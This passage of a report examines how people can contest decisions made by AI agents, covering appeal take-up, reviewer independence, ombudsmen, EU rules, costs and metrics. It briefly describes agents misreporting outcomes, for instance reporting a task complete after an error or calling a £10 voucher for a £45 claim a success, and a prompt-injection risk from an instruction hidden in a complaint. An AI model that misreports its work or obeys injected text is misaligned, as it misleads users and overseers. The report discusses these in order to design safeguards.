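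Robodebt is the strongest evidence against relying on appeals to correct a fault that affects many people. The tribunal identified the exact legal fault that affected hundreds of thousands of people, but the government kept raising debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) lists the tribunal among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". The government eventually gave way and promised refunds to people who had never appealed, which it could have done in 2017.

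Appeals also reveal patterns of faults only where people complain. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives less protection to groups who appeal less. A fault that mostly affects people who don't speak the language of the complaint form may never produce enough appeals for anyone to notice it.

A successful appeal is useful evidence about other people's cases, but it helps those people only if someone looks for the common cause, has the power to order a fix, and can't choose to ignore the problem. Without these conditions, appeals mostly help the few people who make them.

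### How far this applies to agents

Low take-up of appeals will almost certainly extend to small losses caused by agents. If 0.3% of people appeal against a refused medical claim, few will contest a £45 loss. For any agent, a reversal rate covers only the decisions people appeal against, so it is not an error rate. A developer that advertises "we upheld only 10% of complaints" will therefore have shown very little about its product.

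In other respects, agents are a harder case. An insurer or a platform normally tells people that it has refused their claim or removed their post. An agent may make an error and still report that the task is complete, so some users will never find out, and the traveller's companion gets no message at all. Some actions also can't be undone. TikTok can restore a video and Australia could refund a debt, but nobody can take back a health note that a hotel clerk has read.

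Both problems further reduce the number of errors corrected in the invented example. Suppose an agent made the 4,000 errors and half the people affected notice. If 5% of those 2,000 people complain and 70% of them win, the developer upholds 70 complaints. If half of those 70 actions can still be reversed, the developer corrects 35 errors, and the other 35 people get money or an apology.

Agents' actions are also more varied. Insurers refuse millions of claims on similar forms, so appeals are fairly easy to sort by cause. One agent may book the wrong train, email the wrong person and cancel the wrong subscription, and tracing all three mistakes to the same misread date takes more work. The reviewer also needs a record of each action. Appeals Centre Europe couldn't review suspended accounts when the platforms didn't hand over the evidence.

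People skip appeals partly because of the forms, deadlines and waiting, which agents handle well. Dots can already start refund requests, and KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors appeal against refusals. The share of people who appeal could then rise far above any figure in the table. Whether more errors would be corrected depends on how companies respond. They could hire more reviewers or fix the faults behind the complaints, or they could have another agent reject the appeals and suspend the accounts that complain most.

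## How should a review be run and made available?

An AI agent's decision should be reviewed by a person who has the evidence, time and authority to change it, while a change can still help. Many of these disputes are over small sums, such as £45, so the procedure also has to be quick, or few people will use it and few companies will want to pay for it.

Three sources cover most of the steps in a review. The ICO's draft guidance sets a standard for the human intervention that UK law requires after some automated decisions. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), which came a year before its resolution on agents, lists what makes oversight meaningful. Abiri's July 2026 paper on the legitimacy of AI describes what an appeal needs if people are to accept its result. None of these sources includes a test of its recommendations,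 and none is mainly about shopping agents.

### Before anyone looks at the complaint

**Notice.** The person first has to learn that an agent acted. The ICO wants companies to tell the person which factors contributed to the decision and whether another organisation's data influenced it. The rail company's message could read: "Our AI agent refused this refund because our records show that your train ran. If that's wrong, reply here." The ICO points out that unclear information leads people to make unnecessary challenges, so a specific notice also saves the company work.

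People outside the organisation are harder to notify. Legal 500 reports that the ICO wants organisations to have "a clear way to identify when an agent is operating", and suggests that they register each agent to an owner with a set purpose and permissions. A company's internal register doesn't help the traveller's companion. He would benefit from a note on the hotel's booking form that an agent filled it in, with the action number, if the hotel passed the note on to him.

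**Filing.** Abiri asks for easy filing, clear rules on who can complain, and support for those who need it. A complaint about an agent can be very short because the company already holds the record. The person needs to give only the action number, what went wrong and what they want done. An employee relations specialist quoted in Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026) says people often leave out what they want done.

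People should be able to complain about an agent without going through it. An agent that misread someone's words once may also misread their complaint, and its developer has an interest in how the agent words complaints against the developer.

When someone files for a review, the company should immediately pause any further effects of the decision if it can do so safely. The Global Privacy Assembly considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if it comes only after the person has felt the decision's impact. A company can usually stop collecting a disputed debt or sharing disputed data with little risk. Lifting a fraud suspension is riskier, since a real fraudster would complain just to carry on. If the company can't safely pause the effects, it should review the case sooner.

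### Who should review it?

The ICO's draft calls for a trained reviewer who has discretion to change the decision and access to the original facts the system used. The reviewer must also consider any new evidence from the person, and the company should keep a record of how the review was done. The record matters because a reviewer who spends 18 seconds on a file will find it hard to write down what they checked.

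The Assembly also says reviewers need a reasonable workload, colleagues or experts to consult, and no fear of repercussions when they overrule the system. They should be able to ask the affected person questions where appropriate. The Assembly would evaluate reviewers on how diligently they worked, not on what they decided. Under these rules, even a well-trained manager would be a poor choice if every refund reduced their bonus.

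Abiri wants companies to give appeals to a structurally separate unit with its own standards. In practice, the reviewer shouldn't report to the team that runs the agent or to whoever controls the refund budget. A separate unit may struggle to get information from the team it is checking, so Abiri insists on guaranteed access to the record, including material about the system when the decision depends on it. Access should still have limits. Someone reviewing the traveller's refund needs the fare, the train's running times and the agent's steps, but not her other journeys.

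The order in which a reviewer reads the file may matter too. The Assembly warns about anchoring, where the first information someone sees influences their judgement too much. A company could show reviewers the complaint and the evidence first, ask for a provisional view, and only then reveal the agent's reasoning. This is easy to try, though it takes longer and nobody seems to have tested it on an appeals desk.

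The Assembly also suggests "secret shopping", in which an organisation gives overseers some incorrect decisions to see whether they notice. This measures how many good appeals reviewers wrongly reject, which the reversal rate does not. If a company plants 50 wrong refusals and reviewers catch 35, their catch rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The planted cases have to look ordinary, or reviewers will learn to spot them.

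### From the decision to the remedy

UK law allows a month for a challenge to a significant automated decision, which is too long for somebody who needs to travel that week. Abiri wants timelines to be short and published, and silence never to count as a refusal. For small claims, a company could go further and let the customer win if it misses its own deadline. Understaffing the appeals desk would then lose the company money, whereas now it may save money. A default win would be too blunt for large or disputed sums, which should go to an outside body instead.

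The reply should connect the facts to the published rules and answer the person's main points. For example, it might say, "You said the 10:15 didn't run. It ran 40 minutes late. Our rules give half the fare for that delay, so we have paid you £22.50." The traveller can check each of those statements and take the letter to someone else if one is wrong.

Abiri includes "make-whole" measures among the remedies, in which the company puts the person back where they would have been if the mistake hadn't happened. Restoring a wrongly suspended seller's account isn't enough if she lost a week of sales. The reviewer should be able to award the £45 ticket and the cost of a taxi that the mistake made necessary, up to a limit.

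People who lose a review need an outside body to appeal to. For private companies, Abiri suggests an ombudsman (an independent body that settles complaints), a tribunal or a regulator. The company shouldn't decide which cases the outside body can hear. He cites research on Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions. The research found that the board's dependence on Meta could limit its independence, its access to data and the effect of its rulings.

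The last step is to correct similar cases. The ICO wants companies to analyse the results of reviews, since frequent reversals may reveal a fault in the system. The Assembly also wants them to look for errors that reviewers missed, and Abiri proposes a public register of appeals, outcomes and the rule changes that followed. The simplest way to start is to have the reviewer record the cause whenever a complaint succeeds. If the cause is a misread fare code, the company can search its action records for that code and refund everyone affected, without waiting for them to apply. Once the reviewer finds a fault, the company should also have a deadline to fix it or explain publicly why it won't. Without a deadline, a known fault can continue for years, as Robodebt's did.

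### The wrong ticket

On Wednesday the traveller notices that her confirmation says Saturday. She opens the purchase in her agent's app, presses "this is wrong" and types "I asked for Friday". The app attaches her request, the approval prompt and the order. It also stops the agent from doing anything else based on the wrong date, such as moving the hotel booking to match.

Within a few minutes, a reviewer at the developer finds that the request was for Friday, the order was for Saturday and the prompt gave no date. The reviewer asks the rail company whether it will take the ticket back, and repays the £45 if it won't. The user gets her answer that day, while she can still buy a Friday ticket. The developer then searches for other prompts that left out a date.

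Today this route is most likely to fail when the developer rejects a complaint. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026), chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, warns that people who take financial advice from an unregulated AI platform are unlikely to be able to rely on the service if the advice is wrong. The service probably couldn't help with a mistaken train booking either, unless the developer were authorised to provide the payment service. She could sue, but the court fee for a claim of up to £300 is £35, according to The National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*. That is more than three-quarters of what she lost, though she would normally get the fee back if she won.

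An American user might complain to the Federal Trade Commission. By September 2025, its database held about 200 complaints against major AI companies, some about a lack of customer support, according to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*. The agency uses complaints to choose what to investigate but doesn't respond to each one.

Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, compared this with buying a radio. The owner of a faulty radio could complain to the manufacturer and get a replacement or the radio's value, while users of AI systems generally had no equivalent. They argued for a legal right to contest an AI decision swiftly. Four years later, the traveller has little more recourse against her own agent's developer than those users had.

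### The refused refund

Suppose the developer does nothing, and the Saturday train is then cancelled. The rail company now owes her £45, but its agent refuses the refund because the fare is non-refundable. The agent gives her that reason, so she replies that the train never ran. A person checks the running records, reverses the decision and looks for other passengers on the same train whose refunds the agent refused.

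This is the strongest of the three routes, because Britain has a Rail Ombudsman for unresolved complaints about train companies. It can still fail before a complaint reaches the ombudsman. The refusal may give no reason, the passenger's reply may go back to the same agent, and the data protection safeguards may not cover a sum this small. The other passengers on the cancelled train may get nothing unless they complain too.

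She now has two possible claims for one loss, so before paying, each company should check that nobody has already paid her. Many people won't know where to start. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) looks ahead to 2030 and beyond. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it raises the concern that consumers may not know whether a firm, a model provider, a platform or their own agent is responsible when something goes wrong. The first organisation to receive her complaint should therefore accept it and pass it on with the relevant record, because the two companies can work out where it belongs more easily than she can.

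### The companion's data

Before the companion's stay, the hotel sends him a message that mentions his health condition. He asks where the hotel got this information, and it gives him the action number from the booking form. He complains to the hotel and to the developer. The hotel hides the note from its staff, and the developer blocks the agent from sharing his details anywhere else.

The developer's reviewer traces the note to the traveller's email and lists everyone who received it. The hotel deletes its copy. The developer removes the note from the agent's memory and tells the companion in writing what it has done. The original email belongs to the traveller, so it stays in her inbox, but the agent is not allowed to use the note again. The developer then checks whether its agent has been filling in optional health boxes for other guests.

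An ICO (2026) notice reminded businesses that the law would require them to have a data protection complaints process from 19 June 2026. In October the ICO reported that ten large AI developers, including Meta and OpenAI, had made or promised changes such as stronger ways for people to exercise their data rights. Those commitments concern the underlying models, so they may not cover an agent's memory.

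The route usually fails at the first step because nobody tells him. If he finds out, the developer may be unable to find his data. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) summarises a warning from the ICO that agents' complex data flows can make it hard to identify or amend information about a particular person. If the developer refuses to help, consumer dispute schemes are mostly closed to him because he has no contract with the developer. He can complain to the ICO, but it may not take up his case.

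### Reaching everyone affected

Companies can't assume that people who contest an agent's decision use AI themselves. Addleshaw Goddard, citing the Mills Review, reports that 45% of consumers see no benefit from AI in their day-to-day finances and 24% say nothing would encourage them to use it. These groups are older and poorer than average. They will still receive decisions from companies' agents, so they need a phone number and a postal address that reach a person.

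The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) applies this idea to out-of-court dispute bodies, which must let consumers choose between digital and non-digital complaints. It is also meant to stop these bodies from turning people away because a trader's own procedure was unreasonable, for example if it had several compulsory stages. EAPIL's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647 Amending the ADR Framework for Consumer Disputes* (2026) notes that the directive came into force on 19 January 2026, but member states must pass their own measures to comply.

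A friend, a charity or a carer should be able to complain on someone's behalf, with that person's permission, and should have access only to the record in dispute. Paid representatives call for more caution. Harris describes firms that answered a six-page provisional decision with over 200 pages of AI-generated text full of errors, and sometimes charged consumers significant fees. The directive requires helpers to be open about their fees and to act in good faith.

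An **ombudsman** is independent and usually free, but it is slow and can't hear every complaint. Ireland's financial ombudsman received a record 7,004 complaints in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Record number of complaints made to Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman* (2026). Just over 3,100 did not get past the first stage, including almost 1,300 because the person hadn't finished complaining to the company first and 877 because they were outside the ombudsman's powers. Closing a complaint took 8.3 months on average.

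An ombudsman is therefore a poor first place to take a dispute over a £45 ticket, and is more useful as a threat that makes companies take the first review seriously. Some ombudsmen can also look for wider faults without waiting for a complaint. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the public services ombudsman for Wales has this power and has used it to examine homelessness and carers' needs. An ombudsman with the same power could investigate what agents do to people who never find out about it.

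**Small deployers.** A guesthouse with four rooms can't set up a separate appeals unit, but it doesn't need one for most complaints, since the owner can read the file and change the decision. The ICO accepts that a process for challenging decisions needn't be complicated. The owner's main difficulty is getting the record from the company that supplied the agent, so the supply contract should guarantee access to it. Guesthouses could share an outside reviewer through a trade body, and the directive suggests that governments might pay for a trader's first few cases.

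The directive allows dispute bodies to bundle similar cases if they tell the consumers concerned, and member states can let those consumers object to being included. If an agent misread one fare for 1,000 passengers, a reviewer could decide once that the reading was wrong and then check only what each passenger paid. Bundling works less well when the facts differ, for example if some of the passengers' trains ran and others didn't. A bundle contains only people who complained, so it doesn't replace the company's own search for similar cases.

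At least two in five online purchases by EU consumers are from traders outside the Union, according to the directive. Consumers can take those disputes to an EU dispute body only if the trader joins the request, which a trader with a weak case has little reason to do. Traders inside the EU have 20 working days, or up to 30 in complex cases, to say whether they will take part. They can usually refuse, and if they don't reply, the dispute body may close the case. Member states may make participation compulsory, and the directive identifies transport and tourism as sectors where too few traders take part.

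The directive does help with two other problems, though not for a traveller who lives in the UK. It covers digital services that people get in exchange for personal data instead of money, which could include a free AI agent. It also gives people a contact point in their own country that can help them file a complaint and provide machine translations, but can't represent them.

### When AI writes the complaint

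AI has made complaining much easier, and the bodies that handle complaints are struggling to keep up. The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 228,600 new complaints this year, 15% more than it budgeted for, and 273,100 in 2027–28, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service attributes the rise partly to AI and partly to the cost of living. Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who has about 75 staff, rose 54% in 2025, and the office said chatbots were directing more people to it (The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*).

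Complaints have also become longer. The head of a body representing council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints to councils used to be about two pages long and are now mostly around ten times that, as Media Drum World reports. Some cite laws that don't exist. In Wales, AI tools have misinformed people about the ombudsman's powers and prompted complaints before anyone had raised the problem with the public body concerned.

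Much of this helps people who would otherwise have given up. Harris says AI can help people with language or literacy barriers, and some people with neurodevelopmental conditions, explain complicated experiences clearly. Because appeals have been so rare, some of the increase is probably people claiming what they were already owed.

Companies and public bodies shouldn't reject a complaint because AI wrote it. The National Law Review makes this point and adds that it is often impossible to tell whether AI wrote one. It is better to limit what a complaint has to contain. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* says some ombudsmen are already capping the length of complaints or the number of attachments. A cap of 300 words would be harsh in a dispute over years of social care, but it is ample for most disputes about one agent's action if the company has to produce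 its record of the action. The form should ask for facts and leave the law to the reviewer, so nobody has to check invented court cases. People who can't stay within the limit should be able to phone.

### AI in the first stage of review

An agent can help by finding the record, checking whether the train ran and sorting complaints by urgency. It could also pay simple claims. Refusals need more caution, because a customer who is wrongly refused may give up, whereas the company can probably absorb a wrong payment of £45. A sensible rule is that AI may approve claims on its own up to a limit, but anyone it refuses can have a person review the decision.

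The EU directive has a similar rule for dispute bodies. They must tell people in advance if they use automated means to decide a case, and must let those people ask for a human review of the outcome. The rule also covers deciding whether to take a case, but not purely administrative work. This matters because an automated filter could wrongly reject a complaint before any person had seen it. Harris raises the same concern about financial firms, whose systems might filter out complex cases or miss signs that someone is vulnerable. The Financial Ombudsman Service uses AI to support its investigators, but people make the decisions.

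AI could also make it easier to correct a decision. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model map the arguments for a decision and link each one to its source, and that separate software with fixed rules work out which conclusion follows. If a doctor adds that a patient can't safely take a drug, the software recalculates and may change its recommendation. In the refund case, the map might contain the argument "the fare is non-refundable". If the traveller added "the train was cancelled", that would defeat the argument and change the answer to a refund.

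This proposal is based on early prototypes. It leaves open whether checking and correcting the arguments might take longer than working without the system, and how easily people would find the mistakes. Someone would also need to verify the new fact, because customers could falsely claim that a train was cancelled.

### Agents complaining to agents

The traveller's agent could complain directly to the rail company's agent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Mills Review considers this plausible in finance, but only if the systems are reliable and auditable, work with each other, and can pass complex or sensitive cases to people. It could work very well for a cancelled train. The traveller's agent would send the ticket and the claim, and the company's agent would check the running records and pay, without taking up the traveller's or staff's time.

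Harder cases could turn into endless correspondence, because agents could write both sides of an exchange in seconds and keep it going. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk* reports that South Africa's financial ombud already receives AI-written complaints of 150 pages or more and AI-written replies from the companies.

A few rules would prevent most of this:

- Each disputed action gets one case, so that repeated complaints join the existing file.
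- After two automated refusals, the case goes to a person if the user wants to continue.
- The user confirms the facts before the agent files, and approves any settlement.
- The company's agent treats the text of a complaint as evidence and never as an instruction.

The user should approve settlements because an agent might accept a £10 voucher for a £45 claim and report success. The last rule guards against prompt injection, since someone could easily hide an instruction such as "approve this refund" in a complaint.

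Agents also create a fairness problem because they differ in how well they bargain. The Mills Review found that 11% of people who use AI already pay for access. If a refund depended on how persuasively an agent argued, people with better agents would get more of their money back. Simple claims should therefore depend on facts the company can check, such as whether the train ran, and not on how well the claim is written.

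### Can companies afford human review?

Human review of every decision would often be unaffordable, but cost is a much weaker objection to review on request. Suppose the invented company, which makes 100,000 decisions and receives 300 appeals, pays reviewers £20 an hour. Spending ten minutes on every decision would cost about £333,000, while spending half an hour on each appeal would cost £3,000. If agents made complaining so easy that appeals rose twentyfold, to 6,000, reviewing them would cost £60,000, or 60p for each of the 100,000 decisions.

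Even so, half an hour of review costs £10, which makes no sense for a £5 dispute. The company should usually pay such claims unless the same person makes them suspiciously often. For the rest, it can match the effort to what is at stake and whether anyone can undo the harm:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Small loss** | A refused £20 refund: an automated answer at once, and a person within two weeks on request | A £45 ticket for tomorrow: a person the same day, or automatic repayment |
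| **Serious loss** | A disputed £900 hotel bill: collection stops, and a person decides within a week | Health details about to go to a stranger: a person decides before anything happens |

The deadlines are a matter of judgement, but the two criteria have support. The ICO tells companies to consider a decision's impact, and how far people can reverse its effects in time, when they design ways for people to put their case. The Assembly suggests that decisions above a certain level of risk should automatically go to a person before they take effect. When there are too many to check individually, it recommends checking samples.

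A case must count as small only if it is small for the person affected. The form could include a box reading "I need this money this week", which moves the case up a tier. Some people would tick it dishonestly, and the company could accept that until the false claims began to delay the real ones. The company can't use its tiers to take away anyone's legal right to human intervention.

### How to tell whether it works

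Four figures would show most of what an outsider needs to know.

| Measure | What to count | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Time to resolution | Days from the first complaint until the person has the money or correction; the median and the slowest tenth | Closing cases as incomplete and restarting the clock |
| Take-up | The share of people wronged who complain, including people without accounts | Counting only those who finish the form |
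| Reversals | The number of decisions changed, with the cause of each error | Recording refunds as goodwill gestures |
| Repeat errors | Faults that recur after the company has reported fixing them | Giving the old fault a new name |

Reviews shouldn't have a target for how many decisions they reverse. South Africa's financial ombud decided in consumers' favour in about half of credit complaints in 2024 but only 12% of non-life insurance complaints, and these figures alone don't show that it treated either group unfairly. A target would also push reviewers towards one answer, which the Assembly wants to avoid by judging them on diligence.

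Take-up is the hardest to measure, because a count of complaints misses the people who don't complain. The company can estimate it by having reviewers check a random sample of all its decisions. If they check 400 of the invented company's decisions and find 16 wrong, its error rate is about 4%. Because the sample is small, all 100,000 decisions could include anywhere from about 2,000 to 6,000 errors. The 200 wronged people who appealed would be between about 3% and 10% of everyone wronged. Either way, the company would know that nearly all of its errors never reached its appeals desk. At ten minutes each, the 400 checks would cost about £1,300.

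Companies should publish these figures every few months. The EU directive lets dispute bodies publish activity reports every two years, which may be often enough for disputes about household appliances. But a developer can update an agent several times in that period, and an update in June can bring back a fault fixed in March.
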